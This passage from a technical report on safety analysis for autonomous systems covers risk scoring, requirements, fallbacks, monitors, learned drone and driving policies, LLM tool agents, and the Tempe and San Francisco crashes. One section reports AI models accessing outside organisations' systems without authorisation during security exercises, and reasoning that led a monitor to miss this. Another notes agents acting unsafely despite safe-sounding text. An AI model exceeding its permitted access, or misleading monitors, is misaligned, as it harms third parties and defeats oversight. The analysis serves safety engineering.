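| Failure | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vision system misreads its surroundings | 9 | 5 | 7 | 315 |
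| Contaminated data spoil the training | 8 | 3 | 9 | 216 |
| The path planner fails to settle on an action | 7 | 4 | 6 | 168 |
| An attacker feeds false signals to the sensors | 10 | 2 | 8 | 160 |

The attack has the highest severity and could make the vehicle miss a real obstacle, yet it ranks last, below a planning failure whose listed effects are poor routes, erratic movement and longer journeys. If the team had scored the attack's likelihood as 3 instead of 2, the product would be 240 and the attack would rank second. Few teams could support that one-point difference with evidence.

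The scores are ordinal, so they give the order of ranks but not the distance between them. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5, but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product of the scores has no clear meaning. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), which uses these products in radiotherapy, acknowledges that a larger product does not necessarily mean a higher risk. It also says that averaging several raters' scores is not justified, because the scores are ordinal. In a typical example from *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016), scenarios with equal products can differ in actual risk by a factor of almost a thousand.

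The detection score is also a problem because detecting a failure reduces harm only if somebody can act in time. A robot may register a brake fault immediately and still be unable to stop.

The ISO 26262 ratings are ordinal too, but their scales are roughly logarithmic, so each step multiplies the risk by some factor. Adding the ranks is therefore a reasonable approximation of multiplying the underlying quantities. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* still criticises the scales as ambiguous, especially the one for exposure.

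A team that wants a simple ranking can sort the hazards by severity first and use likelihood only to order those of similar severity. The team then reviews every hazard that could kill somebody, however unlikely it is.

### Turning the blind-corner hazards into requirements

Osborne and colleagues wrote six requirements for the scenarios in their blind-corner table. Some are almost ready to test, such as the one that limits the robot to 0.25 metres per second, but others are not. A tester could not tell whether the robot had "taken into account" blind corners when it planned a route, and no detector could satisfy a requirement never to detect a corner falsely.

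Hawkins and colleagues suggest five sentence templates for requirements:

- Always true: The [system] shall [response].
- Triggered by an event: When [trigger], the [system] shall [response].
- Response to an unwanted event: If [trigger], then the [system] shall [response].
- True in a certain state: While [state], the [system] shall [response].
- For an optional feature: Where [feature is included], the [system] shall [response].

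The blind-corner requirements could then read as follows. The 0.25 limit comes from the York study, and the other figures are illustrative.

| Part of the system | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Whole robot | While the robot is within 0.5 metres of a blind corner, the robot shall travel at no more than 0.25 metres per second. |
| Sensing | When a blind corner lies on the planned path, the perception system shall register it at least 2.1 metres before the corner. |
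| Sensing | If the depth camera cannot see as far as the map predicts, then the perception system shall report a blind corner. |
| Deciding | When the perception system reports a blind corner, the planner shall slow the robot at no more than 0.5 metres per second squared. |
| Building | When a robot comes within 2.5 metres of a permanent blind corner, the building management system shall order it to slow to 0.25 metres per second. |
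| Whole robot | If the robot loses contact with the building management system, then the robot shall travel at no more than 0.25 metres per second. |

The sensing distance follows from the robot's braking distance. To slow from 1 to 0.25 metres per second, the robot needs about 0.97 metres on a dry floor and 1.44 metres on a wet floor that halves its braking. The lower speed limit begins half a metre before the corner, so the robot must detect the corner from at least 1.94 metres away, and 2.1 metres leaves a small margin. Osborne and colleagues found such figures difficult to set because they depend on the robot's size, speed and brakes. The team has to recalculate the distance if somebody fits different tyres.

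The limit on deceleration replaces a requirement that the detector be perfect. If the robot detects a corner that is not there, it slows gently and loses a few seconds, and somebody walking behind has time to react. The limit applies only when the robot slows for a blind corner, since it may have to brake much harder for a person in its path.

The first row describes behaviour that an observer can see, and the sensing and deciding rows divide the work among the robot's parts. The team should check that a robot that satisfies the lower-level requirements would also satisfy the first. In this example it would, because a robot that registers the corner at 2.1 metres and slows at 0.5 metres per second squared reaches 0.25 metres per second before the speed limit begins. If the planner's deceleration limit were 0.3 metres per second squared, the robot would need about 2.06 metres to slow down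 and would still be too fast when the speed limit began, even though each part had met its own requirement.

The templates make the structure of a sentence clear, but they do not define its words. "Blind corner" could mean only a bend between two walls, or it could include the space behind a bag left against a desk. Hawkins and colleagues recommend a project dictionary, which might define a blind corner as any place on the path where the robot can see less than a metre of the floor beyond.

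A well-formed requirement can also have unwanted effects. One example in SACE requires a moving robot to sound a warning when a person is present. In a busy corridor, the warning would sound almost constantly, and people would probably learn to ignore it. Another example addresses this problem for the insulin pump by requiring that its alarms not distract nurses unnecessarily.

### Reduced operating domains

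Some requirements apply only after something has gone wrong. A reduced operating domain places extra limits on where or how the system may operate while a particular condition lasts. For example, if one of the delivery robot's scanners fails, the robot might have to stay on its current floor and travel at no more than 0.25 metres per second.

Designers can also restrict which tasks the system performs, instead of where or how fast it performs them. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that reaches emergency roadworks. The car could continue to drive itself at a lower speed, keep its normal speed but only hold its lane while a driver does the rest, or combine the two restrictions.

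The system has to recognise when to change over, and readings close to a limit can make it switch back and forth. An autonomous ship in a channel of varying width might repeatedly hand control to its crew and take it back. Designers can prevent this by setting different thresholds for entering and leaving the reduced domain. They can also add a margin, so a drone that is allowed to fly in winds of up to 15 kilometres per hour could treat 12 as its limit to allow for gusts and inaccurate sensors.

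### Each fallback is a new decision

When a system cannot continue normally, it needs a fallback, such as stopping, pulling over or calling a person. The fallback is another choice that could harm somebody in the wrong circumstances, although designers may think of it as the point where the danger ends. In San Francisco in 2023, a driverless car hit a pedestrian and then tried to pull over while she was still underneath it.

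In SACE's insulin pump example, a pump that loses contact with the patient's electronic records must not change the infusion rate until the connection returns or a healthcare professional acts. This prevents the pump from changing a dose without the latest information, but keeping the current rate is dangerous if the patient's blood sugar is rising. An analysis can miss this hazard if its table has no "connection lost" state, so the team has to add that state and reassess keeping the current rate. The team might then require the pump to alert a nurse within a set time.

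The delivery robot's "stop and wait" fallback needs the same treatment. Stopping is usually safe in an empty corridor, but between the lift doors the robot may first need to clear the doorway, and in an escape route it may need to move to one side. SACE requires teams to repeat the search for hazardous failures whenever they change the design to deal with one, including when they add a fallback.

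Handing control to a person can also create hazards. Hawkins and colleagues cite evidence that drivers can take around 35 seconds to stabilise a car's steering after taking over. At 50 kilometres per hour, the car travels nearly 500 metres in that time. People are poor at monitoring a machine when they rarely have to intervene, and they lose skill through lack of practice. They may also override a system while it is behaving safely, because they do not understand what it is doing.

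### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor checks the system's behaviour against set limits during operation and can trigger a fallback when the system exceeds them. For the delivery robot, the monitor might compare the measured speed with the limit near a blind corner and apply the brakes if the planner has not slowed the robot down.

SACE says the monitor should be independent of the components it checks but may use the same inputs. Sharing inputs weakens the protection, because if a scanner cannot detect a glass door, both the monitor and the planner would miss it. A second identical scanner would have the same limitation, so a different type of sensor is better. Diversity is harder to achieve in software, since separate teams can make the same mistake and separate models can be trained on similar data.

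Setting the limits is one of the biggest difficulties. A monitor that stopped the robot whenever somebody came within a metre would make it useless in a corridor, but with a limit of ten centimetres the robot would stop too late. A monitor can also detect gradual changes. If the robot's stopping distance grows over several weeks, its brakes may need attention while it is still within its limits.

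A monitor also makes decisions, so the team should analyse them in the same way as the robot's. It can intervene or not, and its assessment of the situation may be right or wrong. An unnecessary intervention could cause the sudden stop that the planner was designed to avoid.

### When every option carries risk

Sometimes a table of options has no safe entry for the system's situation. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat, 2026) simulates a truck blocking a T-junction in front of a driverless car. The car can brake, steer round the truck, or make a controlled sideways slide to avoid the truck or soften the impact.

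On a dry road, the researchers tested 1,165 combinations of speed and time to collision. Braking alone avoided 45 per cent of the collisions, and the steering manoeuvres avoided 81 per cent. In 18 per cent of cases, they found no way to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The test cases were evenly spaced on a grid, so these percentages do not predict how often the manoeuvres would succeed in real traffic.

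The time a car needs to stop depends heavily on friction. In the study's formula, the car can stop before the truck only if the time to collision at its current speed is at least v/(2μg), where v is that speed, μ is the friction coefficient and g is gravitational acceleration. At 50 kilometres per hour, the minimum is about 0.7 seconds on a dry road and 2.4 seconds when friction falls to 0.3, a typical value for snow. The formula leaves out reaction time, so a real car would need more warning.

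The best option also depends on the space available. In tests with a narrow gap, steering round the truck never reduced the harm, braking reduced it half the time, and a controlled slide into the truck reduced it three-quarters of the time. There were only eight tests across narrow and wide gaps, too few for reliable rates, but they illustrate why a fixed rule such as "steer if braking will not be enough" could be dangerous.

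Arab and colleagues also report that the steering manoeuvres reduced the loss by about 4.7 levels on average, compared with 3.3 for braking. Their seven levels range from customer dissatisfaction to death, and averaging them has the same flaw as a risk priority number. The collision rates and impact speeds are more informative. The average impact speed fell from 18.9 kilometres per hour with braking alone to about 9 with steering.

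These benefits exist only if the truck is really there. Arab and colleagues list an unnecessary manoeuvre as a hazard, because the car could lose control or another vehicle could hit it from behind. Suppose that an unnecessary swerve causes a crash one time in ten, that unnecessary braking never does, and that all crashes are equally severe. When the truck is real, steering prevents a crash in an extra 36 per cent of cases. Steering then results in fewer crashes than braking only if more than about 22 per cent of the alarms are genuine. The designers therefore need to know the detector's rate of false alarms before choosing between steering and braking.

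Swerving may also shift the danger from the people in the car to someone in the next lane. Hawkins and colleagues point out that the engineers who decide which risks are acceptable are usually not the people exposed to them. The team should therefore write down how it ranked the options and who could be hurt under each, so that others can challenge the choice before the system is used.

The best remedy may be an earlier decision, such as to slow down. In the simulations, steering avoided more than 90 per cent of collisions at 30 to 36 kilometres per hour but only about 35 per cent at 72, so a car that approaches such junctions slowly will less often be left without a safe option. Slowing early also suits the delivery robot when one person is close behind it and another may step out in front. If it has already slowed gradually to 0.25 metres per second, it can usually brake gently and still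 stop in time.

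## Systems whose decisions are learned

The methods described so far assume that someone can identify the step where the system makes a decision. An engineer who programmed the delivery robot's planner can list its options and inspect its world model. If the robot learned to drive by trial and error, an engineer may find only a neural network that turns camera images into wheel speeds.

Engineers call such a network a policy, meaning a function that takes an observation and returns an action. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward after each one. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected value of this sum:

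r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the first reward, r₁ the next, and γ a number just below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. If γ is 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one. Safety influences the policy only through this sum. If passing close to people carries no penalty and saves time, the robot will tend to learn to pass close.

*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) contrasts learned policies with conventional controllers, which have separate parts for perception, route planning and motor control that engineers can check one at a time. A learned policy may have no such parts. It may also fail in situations that were not in its training, where nobody has seen what it does.

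### Substitutes for options and beliefs

| What the analysis needs | What a learned policy may have instead | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Decision points | A new action at every time step | Phases of the task |
| A list of options | A continuous range of motor commands | Kinds of outward behaviour |
| A belief state | Unlabelled numbers inside a network | Tests that change what the sensors receive |
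| A decision rule | The whole network | Tests under disturbance, such as wind or a delayed image |

Senczyszyn and colleagues suggest finding the phases by following the order of the mission, asking experts where the task naturally divides, or grouping situations in which the network's internal activity is similar. The policy still learns the whole task at once, and only the testing is divided. For the delivery robot, the phases might be following a corridor, passing a blind corner, going through a doorway and entering the lift.

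Within each phase, the team can sort recorded runs by the robot's visible behaviour, such as continuing, slowing down, taking a detour or stopping. These categories need numerical boundaries. For example, "slowed down for the corner" might mean travelling below 0.62 metres per second by the time the robot is half a metre from the corner, because above that speed it cannot stop within the distance it can see.

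The belief state is harder to replace. If the robot drives into a grey box, the team could repeat the run with a bright orange box in the same place. If the robot goes round the orange box, the original fault was probably a missed detection. If it hits that box as well, a bad choice becomes a more likely explanation, although the network may have learned to ignore colour.

Senczyszyn and colleagues propose disturbing the system in a planned way to find unsafe behaviour that ordinary runs do not reveal. Their list includes sensor noise, blocking up to half the field of view, delaying images by up to five frames, slow motors, fog, moving obstacles and wind of up to 40 miles per hour. Testing every combination is impractical, because five levels of each of eight disturbances would give 390,625 combinations before any repeats. The researchers therefore recommend concentrating the tests on critical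 regions, and their published example varies only the wind and the arrangement of trees.

### The delivery drone

The example is a simulated drone, modelled on the small Crazyflie 2.0, that carries a package through a forest. It must stay below 15 metres per second, keep at least 0.25 metres from obstacles and deliver the package within 0.5 metres of the target. The losses to prevent are injury, damage to property, damage to the drone and a failed delivery. The researchers name three hazards: the drone comes too close to an obstacle, does not reach its destination, or cannot recover from an excessive manoeuvre.

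The drone trained on the whole mission for 20 million time steps. The researchers then divided the mission into three phases:

1. Take-off and flight towards the destination.
2. Obstacle avoidance.
3. Descent and landing.

The published results concentrate on the second phase. STPA's four types of error gave four unsafe actions:

- The drone does not avoid an obstacle that it is approaching.
- It makes an avoiding manoeuvre when there is no obstacle.
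- It avoids the obstacle too late.
- It avoids the obstacle too weakly to keep a safe distance.

The fourth entry, avoiding too weakly, is a command of the wrong size, but it is listed in the category for commands that end too soon or last too long. The list therefore has no entry for a drone that turns away correctly but swings back before it has passed the tree. Every test also put at least one tree in the way, so the second unsafe action had little chance to appear.

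Each test began with the drone at a fixed distance from the obstacle, and the drone had to reach the same distance on the far side. This makes runs easy to compare, but on a real flight the drone would approach the obstacle at whatever speed and in whatever direction it was flying when the first phase ended. A team should add some tests that run from one phase into the next.

With a single tree, the success rate fell as the wind rose. The last column, calculated for this report from 20 runs at each level, gives the highest true failure rate consistent with the results at 95 per cent confidence.

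| Wind (metres per second) | Success rate | Highest failure rate still compatible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 14% |
| 2.25 | 100% | 14% |
| 4.5 | 95% | 22% |
| 9 | 55% | 65% |
| 18 | 40% | 78% |

Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute most of the failures at 9 metres per second to the fourth unsafe action, in which the drone avoids the tree either too weakly or too strongly. They conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to those it was trained in, with obstacles that do not vary in size and winds of up to 4.5 metres per second.

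### Testing the drone's wind limit

A drone that succeeds 20 times in a row in the calm-air test could plausibly still fail on about one tree in seven. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 20 successes is (1 − p)²⁰, which is 5 per cent when p is about 0.14.

At 4.5 metres per second, the drone failed in one of 20 runs, a result compatible with a true failure rate of more than one in five. Even the observed rate of 5 per cent is high for a forest, because a drone that passed ten trees would have a 40 per cent chance of failing at least once, if failures at each tree were independent.

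The tests show that stronger wind is dangerous, since a fall from 19 successes to 11 is very unlikely to be chance. But they cannot show where the danger begins between 4.5 and 9 metres per second, because the researchers tested no speeds in between. They also cannot show that 4.5 is low enough. Showing a failure rate below 1 per cent with the same confidence would take 299 runs without a failure, and showing a rate below 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000. That is a modest amount of simulation for a policy that trained for 20 million steps.

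Even with more runs, the success rate would not show whether the drone kept a safe distance, because it counts only arrivals. In calm air with one tree, the drone got past every time but came closer than the required 0.25 metres. The paper does not say how close it came or in how many runs. The researchers do not count the breach as a loss, since the drone hit nothing, but keeping that distance is their first safety constraint, and breaking it is their first hazard. They also say they assume every unsafe action leads to its hazard, because STPA considers the worst case. By their own criteria, the drone behaved unsafely in the easiest conditions they tried. Recording the closest distance in every run would have given a second score.

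A cluster of three trees in calm air reduced the success rate to 90 per cent, with several more breaches. Two failures in 20 could be chance, but the breaches again suggest that the policy cuts corners. Obstacles in a forest also vary in size, so the conditions the researchers accept exclude the mission they set out to analyse. The results support keeping this drone out of the forest until it has had more training.

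Senczyszyn and colleagues planned more training, with 3 million steps at each wind level and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles, but left the results to a later paper. The penalty lowers the reward for flying too close without ruling it out, so the policy may still fly too close if that gains enough reward elsewhere. Retraining also changes the network that lands the drone, so the team has to test all three phases again, including those that had no problems before.

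### A driving model that takes instructions

SimLingo is a driving model that takes in camera images and language, including instructions from a user, and produces driving actions with a spoken-style commentary on them. Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, analysed it with the car industry's usual scheme of severity, exposure and controllability. ("VLA" stands for vision-language-action.)

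They defined five functions for SimLingo: processing the camera's information, reaching the destination, commenting on the drive, matching its actions to the language, and rejecting dangerous instructions. They then considered how each function could go wrong in nine situations, such as intersections, overtaking, stopping and reversing. They rated the risk of each hazardous event and set safety goals for the most important ones.

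Almost all of this analysis describes the vehicle as a whole. It covers behaviour a passenger could see, such as whether the car reached its destination or refused an instruction to reverse, but it does not locate where in the network the instruction and the image are combined. If the car reverses towards a pedestrian because a passenger told it to, it may have missed the pedestrian, misunderstood the instruction or given the instruction too much weight. The safety goal is the same in each case, but the remedies differ. Testers could narrow down the cause by giving the same instruction with the pedestrian in plain view, partly hidden and absent.

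The nine situations are also mostly manoeuvres. "Vehicle reversing", for example, does not include whether anybody is behind the car, which determines whether the instruction is dangerous. Yu and colleagues recognise that the safety of an instruction depends on its context. A team that follows them would need to combine each manoeuvre with the people and objects in its operational domain model.

Their main addition is the "safe event", in which the car correctly follows a safe instruction. Conventional analysis records only what can go wrong, so a car that refused every instruction might look perfectly safe. With safe events included, the choice has four outcomes:

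| | The instruction is dangerous here | The instruction is safe here |
|---|---|---|
| The car follows it | Hazardous | Safe event |
| The car refuses it | Correct decision | Needs its own rating |

Yu and colleagues give safe events no risk rating. They want SimLingo to accept safe instructions partly because refusals would incur penalty points in CARLA, the simulator it drives in. On a road, a passenger might shout "stop" because of a child the camera has not registered. Refusing that instruction could kill somebody, so the bottom right cell needs the same attention as the top left.

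*ARGOS* (2026) raises a broader objection to analyses of this kind. Existing methods start from a fixed list of functions, such as "navigate" or "lift", but users can create new behaviour with an open-ended instruction. For example, a user might ask a delivery robot to leave a package "where nobody will trip over it", which no list of functions would include. This is a good reason not to rely on functions alone. But whatever the user asks for, a wheeled robot can still only set its speed and direction and send a few requests to the building. A team can list all of these commands and use unusual instructions as further contexts in which to examine them.

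### Agents that act through tools

A language-model agent plans a step, calls a tool such as an email program, and reads the result before planning the next step. Its network is as hard to inspect as the drone's, but every tool call is a discrete event that another program can record or block, so the calls can serve as decision points.

The agent's own account of its intentions is less useful. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes agents that write correctly about safety and then take an unsafe action, because the text and the tool call pass through separate stages and nothing keeps them consistent. An analysis therefore has to cover the whole sequence of actions, since a check on each written reply could pass an agent that then does something else.

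Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, apply STPA to an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. The agent's three tools list events, change an event and send an email. In their example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and tells the user's colleagues why.

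The researchers began with the people affected and what each of them values. The user values privacy, so a leak of private information is a loss. The other people at the meeting value prompt news, so a delay is also a loss. The researchers therefore required the agent to leave private information out of notifications unless the user authorises it, and to notify everybody else promptly of a change.

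A language model may or may not follow such sentences, so Doshi and colleagues turn them into rules that a separate program would enforce on every tool call:

- Block: private details may not pass into an email.
- Require: after each change to an event, the agent must send one email to every attendee.
- Allow: the first of these emails needs no confirmation from the user.
- Ask: the user must confirm before an email includes private information.

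They tested the idea on a formal model of the tools. Without the rules, the checking software quickly found sequences that leaked private data. With them, it found none among all sequences up to a fixed length, and the agent could still move a meeting and tell people about it. They had not yet built the program to enforce the rules on a working agent.

The guarantee also depends on each piece of data having the correct label, such as "private", because a wrong label lets the data through. The two rules leave other losses uncovered too. An email with the wrong meeting time satisfies both, although it could harm the attendees more than a late one. Doshi and colleagues chose an agent with a narrow job because they consider precise requirements hard to write for a general-purpose one. If one of the tools can run any program, its single entry in the list of options is "run a program", which gives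 almost no information about what could happen.

Other published analyses cover the system around the agent. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) provides prompts for finding causes when an AI system is the controller. The prompts cover the controller's control algorithm, process model, sensors and actuators, as well as delays. The worked example is an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. The prompts do not yet fully cover several agents acting together, or systems that change their own training.

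*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA and two related methods to a coding agent inside a generic AI company. It does not use HAZOP, because that method assumes well-defined steps with a clear design intent, which such an agent may not have. One finding is that a sound safeguard can become useless if monitoring or intervention takes too long. The analysis relies on public documents and covers only the organisational level, so its results help a company assign responsibilities but do not show which of the agent's choices would be dangerous.

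### An exercise connected to the real internet

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, examines four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during security exercises. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the form used for the delivery robot, the hazardous scenario is:

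- Task: the model is looking for a piece of secret information as part of an exercise.
- State of the environment: the internet is within reach, and the system that the model has found belongs to an outside organisation.
- Decision: the model proceeds.

As before, the scenario does not include the model's belief. Anthropic investigated what the models believed in three of the incidents by restarting the models from points in the records and changing the evidence they saw, as a tester might swap the grey box for an orange one.

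| Model | What it said about the system | What reliably stopped it in the reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It is simulated | An unambiguous statement that the system was live on the public internet |
| An internal research model | It belongs to a sealed copy of the internet | A statement, inserted into its own reasoning, that the company was real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It is real but part of the exercise | A note from the operator prohibiting access |

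The table of beliefs needs two facts in the Opus 4.7 case, whether the system is real and whether the model may access it. With only the first, the team would record a true belief and a bad choice. But the original instructions had not said which systems belonged to the exercise. The model acted against the company's system in 67 per cent of reruns with further signs that the company was real, compared with 69 per cent without them. A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to 23 per cent, and the remaining actions were mostly limited to reading.

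A false belief that the systems were not real is a less convincing explanation for Mythos 5's actions. In reruns of one decision point, the model said the system might be real in about 11 per cent of cases, rising to 88 per cent when the signs of a real system were stronger. It went ahead in about 45 per cent of reruns under both conditions. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, the copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgement for about 1 per cent of its actions.

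Anthropic had said in July that the models appeared to believe the targets were simulated. In September it withdrew that claim as too strong, because it had rested on what the models said they believed. A team should treat a language model's written reasoning as one more output to test, even though it looks like the readable belief state that the drone lacks, and so should a monitor. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about half when it could not. The reasoning had led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

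An analysis that lists stopping as an option also needs to check that the system can actually stop. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon the task eight times, but an error in the test software prevented the command from working. The internal research model had no clear way to give up. When Anthropic offered one in reruns, the model always used it within four turns of finding that its original target had shut down.

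Repeating the incident in a simulator does not fully show how newer models would behave. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after saying, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. The danger arises when a model mistakes a real system for a simulated one, a situation that a simulator can only approximate by being convincing.

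The most dependable requirements are therefore those that hold whatever the model infers about its situation. A separate program could check before each exercise that no outside system is reachable, then block every tool call to a system not on an approved list. Similarly, York's building management system slows a robot that has no information about a blind corner. Instructions alone are less dependable. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of reruns when given immediately before the action, but in only 40 per cent when given three turns earlier.

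## Checking whether the analysis missed hazards

An incomplete list of hazardous scenarios looks much like a complete one. An assessor deciding whether to accept it can agree with every entry and still not notice that nobody considered, for example, a visitor's dog. The last step of the analysis is therefore to search for scenarios the team left out.

### What SACE asks the validator to check

Hawkins and colleagues want the developers to check three things about the finished list and to record the results in a validation report:

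- The team has identified all the hazardous scenarios.
- The analysis has considered all the relevant agents, elements of the operational domain model, and decision points with their outcomes.
- Each scenario is unambiguous and detailed enough for somebody to write safety requirements from it.

Nobody can check directly that the list includes every scenario, because that would require a second list already known to be complete. Reviewers can more easily check coverage by looking in the tables for each entry in the domain model, such as the lift or a wet floor. If an entry is missing, the team should have recorded why it does not affect safety. The level of detail is also easy to judge. For example, "The robot fails to stop" is too vague, because a designer could not tell from it what was in the way or how much room the robot had.

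The assessor needs the complete tables to check for missed hazards. Hawkins and colleagues print only nine of the 16 combinations in their example of an object in the robot's path. The seven they omit include all four in which the robot detects an object that is not there, and therefore the sudden stop in an open corridor.

### The claims in the safety argument

In the safety case, the list of scenarios has to support a small set of claims:

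| Claim | Evidence in SACE |
|---|---|
| The team has identified all hazardous scenarios associated with the system's operation | The claims below |
| The team has sufficiently identified the potentially hazardous situations | The two claims that follow |
| It has correctly analysed the decisions relevant to all operating scenarios | The decision analysis report |
| It has adequately considered how the system interacts with its environment | The decision analysis report |
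| Validation gives confidence that the scenarios are adequate | The validation report |

The top claim covers "all" scenarios, but its supporting claims are qualified by "sufficiently" and "adequately", and no evidence could establish more than that. An assessor should therefore treat the top claim as a statement about how thorough the search was.

The team writes the decision analysis report itself, so the validation report is the only evidence from outside the analysis. If the validation report contains only a signature and a date, all the evidence that the analysis is complete comes from the team.

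The argument also depends on the domain model and the operating scenarios, which a separate part of the safety case has to justify. An assessor should read that part first. If the domain model includes only pedestrians who cross at crossings, a team can analyse every decision in the model correctly and still miss the most dangerous decision.

### Ways to look for gaps

To check for missed hazards, Hawkins and colleagues suggest an independent review by a suitably qualified and experienced person, or further analysis, which could include simulation. Developers who already have a system in use can also learn from its records.

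An independent reviewer can find doubtful ratings, unexplained omissions and assumptions that the team no longer notices, but what they find depends on what they know. An assessor could test the reviewer by removing ten known scenarios from the reviewer's copy of the analysis and counting how many the reviewer restores. A reviewer who restores only three has probably missed other scenarios too.

A second analysis, by another team or with another method, gives a rough estimate of how many hazards have been missed. In the hospital study of two antibiotics, the second team found 17 of the first team's 50 failures, or 34 per cent. If the second team also found 34 per cent of all failures, its own list of 50 would imply a total of about 147, which is 64 more than the two teams found together. This estimate is probably too low, because teams with similar training tend to overlook the same things.

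Simulation can cover far more variations of a scenario than a team could discuss. After Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe in 2018, Volvo, which had built the car, simulated 20 variations of her walking speed and angle. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, Volvo's own emergency braking would have avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. But the model assumed that the pedestrian walked in a straight line at a constant speed and that the sensors were ideal, so it could not have revealed a perception fault.

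Field data can include events that nobody thought to model, but only if they happened and somebody recorded them. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. If a person crossed in front of a test car away from a crossing on one journey in a thousand, the fleet would have met 50 such people. Even if none of those encounters ended in a collision, the failure rate per encounter could still be as high as about 6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The operators' interventions could also have hidden failures, and the software changed over time.

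Incident records can suggest that the analysis missed a hazard. Before the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 25 of these, another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. The NTSB does not say whether the test cars had braked unexpectedly, but a reviewer with those figures would at least want to see how the team had rated the hazard of an unnecessary stop.

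### A fair test on past accidents

Another way to test the method is to take a real accident and ask whether analysts could have written the row for it beforehand. Because hindsight makes this look easier than it was, the row should use only facts that the designers had at the time. It must also be specific enough to lead to a requirement. A row that reads "The system misjudges the situation and does the wrong thing" would fit any accident, but it is too vague to have helped prevent one.

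### Tempe, March 2018

Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crossing, as Uber's car approached at about 44 miles per hour. The NTSB's timeline contains two decisions:

| Time before impact | Real-world state | Belief state | Options | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 to 1.5 seconds | A person is walking towards the car's lane | A vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object is standing still or moving along the next lane | Continue; slow down; steer round; brake hard | Continue |
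| 1.2 seconds | The person is in the car's path | A bicycle is in the car's path | Brake hard; brake gently and warn the operator; wait | Wait one second, then brake gently and warn the operator |

Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the danger came from software that misjudged the woman's movement. It lost her tracking history each time it reclassified her, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. At 1.5 seconds it planned to steer around her, but 0.3 seconds later there was no longer room.

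At 1.2 seconds, the system's belief was accurate enough, since a bicycle in the path also calls for braking. The danger now came from the system's choice of action. Molloy and McDermid say the software identified a pedestrian at this moment, but the NTSB found that it never did. Instead, the predicted path changed.

Uber designed the one-second wait because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently and unnecessarily. The wait was meant to give the software time to verify the hazard or the operator time to take over. If a collision was unavoidable after the wait, the car would only slow gradually, because the design did not allow hard braking just to reduce the force of an impact.

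The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how much the wait raised the impact speed. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. If it had begun to brake 1.2 seconds earlier, the impact speed would have been between 30 and 35. The reduction is small because Uber also limited how quickly the braking force could build up. Under the looser limit that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been a little over 20. An analyst who listed "brake hard" as an option would have had to ask how hard the car could brake in the first second.

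Analysts could have listed both decisions. The system's design did not account for jaywalking, but four signs on the central reservation told pedestrians not to cross there, so the city evidently expected some to try. The wait was a deliberate feature, and a table would have shown its benefit when nothing was there alongside its danger when somebody was. The team could not have foreseen the exact sequence of classifications, but they did not need to, because applying "intermittent" to the classification would have led them to ask what happened to the object's history.

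Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for handling commands from both. A team using STPA would probably have found this conflict and asked what the car lost when one controller was disabled. After the crash, Uber changed its radars' frequency and agreed with Volvo which system's braking commands would take priority, so that both systems could run together.

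The NTSB found that Uber's test division lacked risk assessment mechanisms and staff with a background in safety management. A systematic search could therefore have found the hazards in the Tempe crash, so the crash is weak evidence of how often a careful search misses hazards.

Uber later simulated the crash with newer software, which recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. This result is good evidence about this row but weak evidence about any other, because the engineers already knew what the software had to handle.

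### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the lane of a driverless car operated by Cruise. Cruise commissioned the fullest technical account of the crash from Exponent, an engineering consultancy, and filed it with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). Koopman (2024) describes the filing as 86 redacted pages on the technical causes and 109 pages by a law firm, largely on who at Cruise knew and said what.

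The first impact was hard to avoid. The car would have had to start braking 0.78 seconds beforehand, just as the pedestrian landed in its lane, and it started at 0.25 seconds. Exponent thought that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. The decision that matters here came after the car had stopped:

- Real-world state: the pedestrian is under the car, which is already in the outermost lane.
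- Belief state: the collision was on the car's side, and the car has not yet reached an acceptable place to stop.
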